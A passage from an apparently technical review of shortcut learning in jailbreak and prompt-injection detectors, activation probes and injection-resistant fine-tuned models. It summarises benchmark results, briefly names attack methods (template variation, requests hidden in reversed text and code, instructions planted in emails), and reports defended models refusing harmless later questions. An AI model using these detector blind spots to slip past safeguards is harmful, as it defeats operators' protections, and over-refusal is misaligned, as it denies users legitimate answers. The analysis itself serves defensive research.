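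If researchers keep only the attacks that worked, the mix of attacks in their dataset also depends on the model they attacked. *SoK* tested 16 jailbreak methods on the same 100 harmful requests. Against GPT-5.2, the methods succeeded 4.7% of the time on average, but GPTFUZZER, which varies existing jailbreak templates, succeeded 41.8% of the time. It would therefore supply more than half of the prompts in a dataset of the successful attacks. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the best method was CodeChameleon, which hides the request in reversed text and code, and it would supply about 39% of the successful prompts. A detector's training data would therefore be mostly templates if the attacks targeted GPT-5.2, but would include a lot of code if they targeted Claude Sonnet 4.

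Finally, datasets define attacks differently. JailbreakDB labels a plain harmful request as a jailbreak even if it uses no trick, and records in a separate column whether the writer applied a jailbreak technique. Someone building a detector only for prompt injections could reasonably label the same request benign, because it doesn't try to override instructions. Pooling datasets with different rules gives similar texts opposite labels. A detector can then predict all the labels correctly only by working out which dataset each text came from, because the meaning of the text no longer determines the label. This is worse than an ordinary confound, which still lets the detector learn the intended rule.

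### Why a larger pool does not help

JailbreakDB, from October 2025, has more than 1.5 million prompts and is a good test of whether combining enough datasets would average out these differences.

At least one source, DAN, supplies both jailbreaks and benign prompts. DAN is the collection of Reddit and Discord prompts described above, and its benign entries match the ordinary prompts that its creators released in May and December 2023. WildJailbreak, the largest source of jailbreaks in the pool, was also designed with harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones in form. But only 14 sources are benign, so at least 34 of the 48 jailbreak sources contribute no harmless prompts, and a detector can still label their prompts correctly by recognising the source.

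The pool is also less varied than the number of sources suggests. WildJailbreak and ReNeLLM, a method that uses a language model to rewrite harmful requests, together supply 58% of the jailbreaks, while DAN supplies 0.3%. Weighted by source size, the jailbreaks average about 1,300 characters and the benign prompts about 650. A single large source can create most of such a difference, even though it looks like a general property of attacks. Without TrickLLM, the jailbreak average would be about 830 characters.

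*SoK* recommends testing defences on jailbreak prompts sampled as evenly as possible across sources, and reporting a result for each source. This is sensible, because a high overall score could otherwise mean only that a detector does well on WildJailbreak and ReNeLLM. Sampling evenly keeps large sources from dominating, but it gives more weight to the many small ones. Most of the 48 sources also have no harmless counterpart, so the link between source and label remains.

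Li and Liu's training data are somewhat better mixed, since six of their public sources supply both attacks and harmless text. Even so, their published counts imply that a rule using only the source would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% for labeling everything benign.

### Harmless prompts with alarming words

The first tests for shortcuts in this field looked for false alarms. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which checks whether chatbots refuse questions they should answer. It has 250 safe prompts with alarming words or topics, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, called contrasts, that look similar but ask for something harmful. Without the contrasts, a chatbot could get a perfect score by answering everything. Researchers later used XSTest on detectors as well.

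Reusing XSTest in another dataset can also introduce wrong labels. Li and Liu list 450 prompts from a copy of XSTest as benign training data, which is the size of the whole set, including its 200 unsafe contrasts. The benign label fits if only injections count as attacks, but for a detector of harmful requests it would be wrong on those 200 prompts.

In October 2024 Li and Liu released NotInject, a similar test for prompt-injection detectors. They suspected that detectors reacted to words such as "ignore" regardless of context. One of their examples is "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?", which ProtectAI's second detector classified as an injection.

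To choose the words, Li and Liu ranked every word by how often it occurs in a set of injections and, separately, by how often it occurs in a set of benign prompts. For each word w they calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is its rank in the benign set and R_m its rank in the malicious set, and rank 1 is the most frequent word. A word that ranks 50th among the injections and 5,000th among the benign prompts has a difference of 4,950, so it is a strong candidate. GPT-4o-mini then removed candidates that it did not consider especially frequent in attacks. Three people with security expertise rated the rest from 1 (rarely found in attacks) to 5 (frequently), and Li and Liu kept words with an average above 3.

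This left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences with them, and both the model and human reviewers checked that none contained an attack. The 339 resulting inputs are split equally into three levels of difficulty, with one, two, or three trigger words per input.

The filtering step makes the word list more believable, but it also limits what the test can find. The word counts would have picked up accidental differences between the two sets, such as a name in a template or a word from one game's system prompt. The reviewers' job was to remove words that seemed unrelated to attacks, which are the cues nobody would think to test. NotInject therefore measures whether a detector overreacts to words that people already associate with attacks, but it can't show whether the detector relies on cues such as LIGHTHOUSE, the layout of an email or the length of a prompt.

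Li and Liu compared detectors on NotInject and measured how many injections each caught in BIPIA and Lakera's PINT benchmark.

| Detector | NotInject, one word: correct | Two words | Three words | PINT injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fmops | 5.3% | 5.3% | 6.2% | 98.3% | 88.7% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 7.1% | 3.5% | 98.3% | 84.7% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
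| ProtectAI v2 | 76.1% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 88.5% | 8.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 90.3% | 92.9% | 79.6% | 96.4% | 12.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 16.9% | 39.7% |
| Llama 2 chat, as a judge | 82.3% | 79.7% | 67.3% | 21.8% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 95.6% | 85.8% | 78.8% | 92.2% | 66.0% |
| InjecGuard | 91.2% | 89.4% | 81.4% | 86.4% | 68.3% |

The three detectors at the top flagged almost everything in NotInject, but they also flagged many other harmless prompts. Prompt Guard flagged 93% of the benign prompts from another test set, WildGuard, and 53% of those in PINT. Fmops and Deepset flagged about half of WildGuard's benign prompts and more than 80% of PINT's. Detectors that flag this many benign prompts would do badly on almost any benign test, so their NotInject scores are weak evidence that trigger words fooled them.

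The evidence of reliance on trigger words is much better for ProtectAI v2. It correctly classified 97% of PINT's benign prompts and 75% of WildGuard's, but only 57% of NotInject's overall, and it did much worse on prompts with two trigger words than on those with one. Such reliance would explain both the low NotInject score and the drop with a second trigger word.

Some of the decline from one word to three could come from the topic, however, because the mix of questions also changes. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 one-word inputs but only 19 of the three-word inputs, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. Changing one word in an otherwise identical sentence would separate the effect of the words from the effect of the topic.

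Llama Guard 3 has the best NotInject score but is one of the worst detectors in the table. It is designed to recognise harmful content, and it caught only 17% of PINT's injections. NotInject contains no attacks, so a program that never flagged anything would score 100%. Li and Liu describe a score near 50% as close to random guessing. A coin toss would score about 50%, but neither that score nor 100% means much without knowing how many attacks the detector catches. XSTest provides this check by including unsafe prompts as contrasts.

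A detector that relies on trigger words should also miss attacks that don't contain them. ProtectAI v2 and Lakera Guard caught most injections in PINT but only 9% and 12% in BIPIA, where attackers' instructions sit inside emails and other documents. The two detectors could be relying on familiar wording, but they could also have had little training on instructions inside documents, or their developers could have defined attacks more narrowly. Lakera made both PINT and Lakera Guard, so the detector may score high on PINT partly because both reflect the same idea of what an injection looks like.

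### A remedy and its side effects

Li and Liu also tried to remove the trigger-word shortcut, with a method they call "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". They first trained their detector, InjecGuard, in the usual way, then gave it every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so if the detector flagged one, it had probably learned a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences from random combinations of one to three flagged tokens. Li and Liu added these sentences to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch.

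This search is more open than the one behind NotInject because nobody has to guess which words matter. It could find a stray formatting symbol as easily as "ignore". But it can only find single tokens that work as cues on their own, so it misses cues such as length, layout and language.

| Training data | NotInject: correct | Other benign prompts: correct | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% |
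| Public datasets and 435 generated attacks | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Public datasets and harmless trigger sentences | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% |
| All three | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

In the second row, adding 435 generated attacks, less than 1% of the training data, lowered the detector's score on NotInject by 11 percentage points, although its score on other benign prompts went up. GPT-4o-mini wrote both these attacks and the NotInject sentences, so the detector may have learned to associate that model's style with attacks. Another possible explanation is that the new attacks strengthened its reaction to trigger words. Li and Liu didn't test the two explanations separately.

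Adding the harmless sentences more than reversed the loss. It also worked better than an existing method for reducing shortcuts, which raised NotInject accuracy to 86.7% but lowered the share of attacks caught from 76.0% to 65.5%. Retraining from scratch was important, since fine-tuning the existing detector on the new sentences raised its NotInject accuracy to only 68.1%.

It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to harmless prompts from other sources. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the training sentences and the NotInject test sentences, using the same prompt and building each sentence around one, two or three suspicious words, although Li and Liu point out that their method doesn't use an over-defence dataset for training. InjecGuard could therefore do well partly by recognising how GPT-4o-mini writes harmless sentences around such words. The best evidence against this explanation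 is that accuracy also rose on PINT's hard negatives (harmless prompts that resemble attacks), from 87.9% to 91.2%. The method therefore helps outside NotInject, but it removed only about a quarter of the errors on PINT's hard negatives, compared with nearly two thirds on NotInject.

InjecGuard's training data include the training portion of BIPIA, with 558 attacks and 558 harmless examples, so its 68% score on BIPIA's injections doesn't measure performance on an unfamiliar source. ProtectAI's 9% on the same test may measure that, so the two scores are hard to compare.

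The remedy can also make the detector miss more attacks. Li and Liu tried different numbers of harmless sentences and chose 1,000 because it gave the best average over three scores, one of which was the NotInject score. With 500 sentences, the detector was right on 74.6% of NotInject and caught 80.6% of attacks. With 2,000, it was right on 92.6% of NotInject but caught only 71.1% of attacks. Judged by NotInject alone, the 2,000-sentence version would look like the best of the three, although it missed the most attacks.

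## Controlled experiments on what detectors respond to, 2025 to early 2026

NotInject's harmless sentences differ from ordinary prompts in topic and authorship as well as in their alarming words, so a false alarm on them can have several causes. Two later papers tried to separate such causes by changing one feature of a prompt. One studied probes for harmful requests, and the other studied language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection.

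### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar sources

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined a kind of probe that earlier researchers had proposed for catching harmful requests. They tested seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they recorded the last layer's activations at the last token of each prompt, then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on those activations to separate malicious prompts from benign ones.

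Accuracy on a held-out fifth of the data was above 98% for every pairing of one malicious dataset with one benign dataset. Probes trained on Alpaca and one of two malicious datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, were then tested on three new datasets: Dolly, which is benign, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are malicious.

| Model | Malicious training data | Familiar sources: correct | Dolly: correct | HarmBench: correct | AdvBench: correct |
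|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Across all seven models, the probes' accuracy fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on Dolly but by at least 56 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, because the probes classified most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts as benign. The largest losses were about 99 points, and the larger Llama and Gemma models did worse than the smaller ones on both malicious datasets.

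The form of the training prompts may explain this. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist mainly of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mainly of instructions. A probe could do well in training by treating questions as malicious, but it would then miss harmful instructions. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but another of their results fits it. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, still scored 94% to 98% on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval. A question mark at the end of the prompt might be enough to produce those scores.

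In their first study, Wang and colleagues compared the probes with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each word or short sequence of words as separate evidence for one class or the other. Using single words and word pairs, it scored between 84% and 100% on familiar sources, and above 95% on most pairs of datasets. This blind baseline shows that wording alone is nearly enough to separate the two classes in these datasets.

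Only a test that is hard to pass from wording alone can show whether probes rely on more than wording. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, and tested each probe on types of prompt that were not in its training data. Probes on four models had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the text, so the probes were picking up something that counts of words and characters missed.

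### Removing the harm and keeping the sentence

In the second study, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each malicious prompt with something harmless while keeping the prompt's grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then gave these rewrites to probes trained on the original malicious prompts and a benign dataset.

The correct label for a rewrite is "benign", so accuracy on the rewrites is the share that the probe labelled benign. A probe that responded to harm should label these harmless prompts correctly and score high, though the paper confusingly predicts that it would do much worse on them. The low scores mean that the probes kept flagging prompts after the harm was gone.

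In the third study, GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing the phrasing and sentence structure. All the probes in this table used Alpaca as their benign training data.

| Model | Malicious dataset | Originals: correct | Harmless rewrites: called benign | Paraphrased rewrites: called benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
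| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The Llama probe for AdvBench flagged 79.4% of harmless rewrites, but only 4.0% after GPT-4o rephrased them. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes had learned "instructional patterns", meaning the typical form of a malicious request. They also found that probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which they attributed to trigger words.

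Changing the benign training data or the type of classifier made little difference. The Llama probe labeled 21.4% of the AdvBench rewrites benign when its benign training data came from Dolly instead of Alpaca. On Gemma's activations, logistic regression and a small neural network were also 99.0% accurate on the originals, and all the classifiers labeled only about 23% to 30% of the rewrites benign.

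Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, which suggests that they could recognise harm even where the probes failed to. The comparison covers only the original prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models would also have judged the rewrites correctly.

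### Lost ranking or a shifted threshold

All of these results are accuracies at a fixed threshold, and Wang and colleagues do not report AUROC. Suppose a probe flags everything that scores above 0, and gives the harmful originals a score of 5, the harmless rewrites 2 and ordinary Alpaca prompts −3. It would flag every rewrite, so its accuracy on them would be 0%. But its AUROC would be 1, because it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and raising the threshold to 3.5 would remove all the errors.

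The published figures put a limit on how good the ranking can be. Let f be the share of benign prompts that the probe flags and t the share of attacks that it flags. If we draw one of each at random, the benign prompt is above the threshold and the attack below it with probability f × (1 − t). The probe has ranked every such pair wrongly, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval flagged 20.8% of Dolly's harmless prompts (f = 0.208) and 16.5% of HarmBench's harmful ones (t = 0.165), so its AUROC on this pair of datasets can be at most about 0.83. The probe therefore separated the two datasets far less well than it separated familiar sources, where it was near-perfect, and changing the threshold could not close that gap. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's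 harmful ones.

For other probes, a shifted threshold could explain most of the loss. The Llama-3.1-70B probe flagged only 0.5% of HarmBench, but also only 5.4% of Dolly, so its AUROC could be as high as 0.95. The possible AUROC is even higher for the rewrites. Assuming the Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 99.5% of the AdvBench originals, it could have ranked them above the rewrites with an AUROC of up to 0.996. The experiment shows that the probe's decisions depend heavily on the form of the sentence, but it can't show that the content has no effect on them.

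Tsatsos reported ranking and threshold results separately and described the findings as a partial reproduction of Wang and colleagues' work. The test data came from OR-Bench, which has 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but are labelled benign and 655 prompts labelled toxic. On these, the AUROC of the probes trained on XSTest fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding benign prompts and no more than 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

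Thresholds did not carry over either. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes ranked prompts less accurately on the new source, and their scores also shifted relative to the old threshold. Some of the apparent errors could come from OR-Bench's labels, which its own automated moderation produced.

### Is one pair of datasets a fair test?

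Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one malicious and one benign dataset because earlier papers had done so, which makes their experiments a fair test of those papers' claims. The experiments are a weaker test of what probes can do in general, because this training never penalises a probe for learning to recognise the dataset. More varied training data might produce a better probe.

A detector trained on a single pair of datasets can still work on others. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 benign prompts from Alpaca to find the direction in a model's activations that best separated the two classes. Averaged over 12 small models, this direction ranked prompts from HarmBench, an unseen malicious dataset, above Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of 0.961 and above the safe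 prompts in XSTest with an AUROC of 0.979. The figures for JailbreakBench, also malicious and unseen, were 0.962 and 0.975.

The two papers differ in training data, model size and measure, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Llorente-Saguer also removed punctuation from the ends of prompts before training. Before this removal, every AdvBench prompt in Llorente-Saguer's copy of the data ended with a punctuation mark and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so a rule based only on final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99. Wang and colleagues do not describe a similar step, and their probes used the activations of the last token, which is often a punctuation mark.

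The good XSTest results may also reflect a shortcut. Llorente-Saguer compared only the safe prompts from XSTest, which are mostly short questions, with harmful instructions from other datasets, so the direction may partly separate questions from instructions. Comparing the safe prompts with XSTest's own unsafe prompts would have ruled that out.

Which tokens a probe uses may also matter. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested probes for high-stakes conversations, a different task from spotting harmful requests. Every probe's score fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on an unseen dataset. The two probes that used only the last token scored lowest, at about 0.69, while the best probe averaged over all tokens and scored 0.774. But Llorente-Saguer's last-token probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.972 on four models, so the choice of tokens probably does not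 fully explain the failures that Wang and colleagues found.

### Cues that the rewriting adds

GPT-4o wrote both the harmless rewrites and the paraphrases, so the prompts' author changed along with their content and form. GPT-4o was also told to use harmless words that sounded like the harmful ones, with "lauder clothes" as an example for "launder money". Sentences like that are unlike anything in either training dataset, but a binary probe still assigns them one of its two labels.

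The paraphrases are a bigger concern, because an earlier OpenAI model had generated Alpaca's instructions. If GPT-4o's paraphrases resemble Alpaca in style, a probe trained with Alpaca as its benign class could classify them as benign because of that resemblance. Paraphrasing could also have changed the final punctuation. Either effect would produce the jump from 20.6% to 96.0% even if the probe had learned nothing general about the form of malicious requests.

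Having GPT-4o paraphrase the harmful originals in the same way, while keeping them harmful, would help settle this. If the probe labeled those paraphrases benign too, its 96.0% on the harmless paraphrases would mean only that paraphrasing leads it to label any prompt benign. If it still flagged them, it would have to be using some of the content.

Deleting cues can also have side effects. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the removal of highly predictive words. Losing information alone should have left the AUROC near 0.5. Instead, the probes ranked most malicious prompts below benign ones, so the edited prompts still differed in a way that affected the scores. The drop is good evidence that the probes depended on those words, but it doesn't measure how the probes behave when the words are simply absent.

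### Models fine-tuned to resist injection

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, examined two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that fine-tune a language model to follow its operator's instructions and ignore instructions planted in other text. StruQ uses special markers to separate instructions from data, and SecAlign trains the model on pairs of desirable and undesirable responses. The models answer prompts instead of labelling them as detectors do, but they also learn from examples of attacks and can pick up similar shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Mistral with and without these defences, and looked for three biases.

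The test for position bias used prompts that each combined two unrelated, harmless questions from the same benchmark. These results are for MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

| Model | First question: refused | Second question: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no added defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
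| Mistral, no added defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the defended models refused 34% to 74% of second questions and 4% to 14% of first questions.

The Llama prompts, however, place the second question in a separate segment marked as input, and the defences train models not to follow instructions in that segment. A defended Llama model that skips the question may therefore be behaving as intended. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the same user message, so their results are better evidence that position matters. In a further test with five-question prompts, Mistral with StruQ answered the second and later questions far less often, while the undefended model's response rate stayed stable.

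Li and colleagues counted a response as "refused" whenever they could not extract a valid answer, including when the model stopped after the first question. Llama 3 with StruQ wrote shorter responses than the undefended model. Fine-tuning might have taught the models to give one short answer, which would produce the same figures even if they did not treat later text as suspicious. Counting explicit refusals separately from missing answers would help distinguish these explanations.

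To test the second bias, trigger words, Li and colleagues compared detectors' results on ordinary benign prompts with their results on the 113 NotInject prompts that contain three trigger words each. They then deleted the trigger words and retested the prompts. The detectors below are separate classifiers, not fine-tuned chat models.

| Detector | Ordinary benign prompts: flagged | NotInject: flagged | NotInject without trigger words: flagged |
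|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The paper states that inserting a single trigger token increases false refusals by up to 50%. That figure is based on the 49.4-percentage-point gap between Lakera Guard's first two results, but those results come from different datasets, and the prompts with trigger words contained three each. When Li and colleagues deleted the words from the same prompts, Lakera Guard's rate fell by only about 11 points. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, unless the deletions left broken sentences that the detector also flagged. In an earlier study, Li and Liu found that Lakera Guard flagged only about 20% of the three-word prompts, so the product or its settings may also have changed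 between the two studies.

The evidence against ProtectAI v2 is stronger, since deleting the trigger words lowered its rate by 30 points. The effect on the fine-tuned models was smaller. When asked whether a prompt was an injection, Llama 3 with SecAlign flagged none of the ordinary prompts and 15.9% of the NotInject ones, while Mistral with SecAlign flagged almost none in either set. Li and colleagues also write that inserting a harmless technical term instead of a trigger word did not raise refusals, but their tables give no figures for this control.

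The third bias concerns unfamiliar topics. Li and colleagues averaged accuracy over GPQA, MMLU and AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama 3's average fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% with StruQ and to 10.1% with SecAlign. The researchers attribute the losses to topics missing from the defences' training data.

Unfamiliar topics may explain why the defended models got worse at answering harmless questions, but the experiment can't show this because it has no comparison with familiar topics. The paper describes these prompts as single questions, but three of the four averages for defended models are within 0.1 points of those in the two-question experiment, so the losses probably include unanswered second questions. On first questions alone, accuracy on MMLU still fell from 68.0% to 60.0% with one defence and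 55.0% with the other for Llama 3, and from 45.5% to about 30% with either defence for Mistral.

### Changing the cue and the intent separately

Both papers come close to a design that can distinguish reliance on a shortcut from recognition of attacks. In that design, researchers choose one suspected cue and prepare four versions of each prompt, so that attacks and harmless prompts each occur with and without the cue. A badly confounded benchmark contains mostly attacks with the cue and harmless prompts without it. A detector that responds only to the cue and one that responds only to intent give the same answers on those two versions.

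| Share flagged | Attack with cue | Attack without cue | Harmless with cue | Harmless without cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only to the cue | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Responds only to intent | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B probe for AdvBench | 99.5% | Not reported | 79.4% | 4.0% |

In the last row, the cue is the sentence form of the AdvBench requests. Changing the form of harmless prompts lowered the flagged share by 75.4 points, while removing the harm but keeping the form lowered it by only about 20 points. At this threshold, the probe responded more to form than to content. The comparison lacks harmful requests reworded in a different form, which would show whether changing the form also lets attacks through.

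The same model or person should edit all four versions, including those whose meaning stays the same, so that the editor's style does not become a new cue. People should then check that each edit changed only what was intended. Besides the share of prompts flagged, researchers should report how often an attack scores higher than its harmless counterpart with the same cue, which does not depend on the threshold. A cue that raises every score slightly is a minor problem if attacks still score well above harmless prompts, but a serious one if harmless prompts outscore attacks.

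Swapping words is not always possible. In an indirect injection, the instruction is part of the attack, so rewording it so that it is no longer an instruction may remove the attack too. Researchers can instead keep the sentence and change where it appears, for example by moving a request to forward a message from the user's own prompt into an email that an agent is summarising. A detector that gives both versions the same score is responding to the wording, even if it does well on a benchmark where only the attacks contain such sentences.

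## Testing prompt-attack detectors on datasets they never saw, 2026

Editing prompts can only test cues that a researcher already suspects, while leaving a whole dataset out of training tests all of its peculiarities at once, including those nobody has noticed. Several groups tested attack detectors this way in 2026. Scores usually fell, but it is less clear how much of the drop came from shortcuts.

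### The procedure

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) takes as many rounds as there are datasets. In round i, the researcher trains a detector on every dataset except Dᵢ and then tests it on Dᵢ:

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here f₋ᵢ is the detector from that round and M is a measure such as accuracy. With three datasets A, B and C, the first detector trains on B and C and labels A, the second trains on A and C and labels B, and the third trains on A and B and labels C. Every prompt gets exactly one prediction, as in cross-validation, but the detector that makes it was trained without any prompts from the same dataset. The researcher can report a score for each dataset or a single score for the pooled predictions.

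The idea of testing detectors on unseen datasets comes from domain generalization, a branch of machine learning in which researchers train a model on data from several settings, or domains, such as different hospitals, and test it on one absent from training. Fomin credits the original protocol to two 2021 works, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and *WILDS*, and claims only to have applied it to prompt-attack detectors, with each dataset as a domain. The main drawback is that the detector must be retrained for each held-out dataset. A round takes minutes for a simple probe, but fine-tuning a large model once per dataset could take too much compute to be practical.

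### What the dataset alone gives away

Fomin's benchmark has 105,034 prompts, 47% of which are attacks. The source-only rule assigns each prompt the more common label in its dataset, so the rule's accuracy can be calculated from the published counts.

| Datasets | Prompts | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Six with only attacks | 23,120 | 23,120 |
| Five with only benign prompts | 40,922 | 40,922 |
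| BIPIA (95.3% attacks) | 15,000 | 14,295 |
| WildJailbreak (90.5%) | 2,210 | 2,000 |
| Jayavibhav (49.7%) | 10,000 | 5,030 |
| Qualifire (40.0%) | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Deepset (37.2%) | 546 | 343 |
| SafeGuard (30.3%) | 8,236 | 5,740 |
| Total | 105,034 | 94,450 |

The source-only accuracy A is therefore 94,450 / 105,034, or 89.9%. Fomin does not report this figure, which is calculated from the published counts. Using the same counts, ranking each prompt by the share of attacks in its dataset gives a source-only AUROC of about 0.974.

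### Results on 17 datasets

Fomin's main detector is a linear probe, a logistic regression on the last-layer activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation, 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation with all predictions pooled. The workshop abstract reports only the 8.4-point gap between cross-validation and LODO, and the revised paper adds three more models.

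| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | LODO AUROC | Gap in points, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUROCs for the smallest model imply a gap of 16.9 points, so one of the three figures reported for it is slightly off. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer that did best under LODO, so their LODO scores are a little too favourable.

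The probe scored 0.996, while the best possible ranking by source alone would score 0.974. The probe must therefore have separated attacks from benign prompts within some of the mixed datasets, as well as telling datasets apart. Results on the six datasets with official test sets show how much of this carried over.

| Dataset | Accuracy on its official test set | Accuracy under LODO | Gap in points |
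|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for each dataset come from different samples, and Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap could easily be chance. The gap for jayavibhav is far too large to be chance. Half of jayavibhav's prompts are attacks, so recognising the dataset would give an accuracy of only about 50%. The probe had learned something that separates the two classes within jayavibhav, much of which it did not learn when trained only on other datasets. A mixed dataset can therefore have the same problem as a pair of single-class datasets, for example if its compiler took the attacks from one place and the harmless prompts from another.

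Across all 17 datasets, the probe classified 81.8% of prompts correctly under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, below the 89.9% achievable by knowing only which dataset each prompt came from. Its accuracy ranged from 42.8% on HarmBench to 99.6% on Dolly. The results also depended heavily on the language model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

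Such all-or-nothing results are possible because the prompts in a dataset share a format, and a detector tends to get them right or wrong together. Fomin's 95% confidence interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, is therefore much too narrow to predict performance on another unseen dataset. It treats the benchmark's 105,034 prompts as independent evidence, although such a prediction can draw on only 17 datasets.

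### Scores from different detectors

LODO's pooled AUROC could exaggerate the gap because it ranks scores from different detectors together. Suppose a benchmark has two datasets of equal size, each half attacks and half benign prompts. The detector tested on the first dataset scores attacks at 0.3 and benign prompts at 0.1. The detector tested on the second scores attacks at 0.9 and benign prompts at 0.4. Each detector ranks its own test prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. In the pool, however, the first dataset's attacks score below the second dataset's benign prompts, so a quarter of the attack-benign pairs are in the wrong order and the AUROC is 0.75.

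Cross-validation also pools scores from several detectors, but these learn from nearly identical mixtures of data, so their scores are comparable. In LODO, each training set lacks a different dataset, so the scores may be less comparable. The effect could be large in Fomin's benchmark because, going by the counts above, about 98% of its attack-benign pairs match an attack with a benign prompt from a different dataset. Computing AUROC within a single dataset avoids the problem, but 11 of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so Fomin can report only accuracy at a fixed threshold for those.

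David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, report both kinds of AUROC. They ran LODO on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts, using five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B. Only seven datasets contained both classes. This isn't an independent replication, since Fomin is a co-author and many datasets are the same.

| Probe | Mean AUROC within the seven datasets | Pooled AUROC over the same seven |
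|---|---|---|
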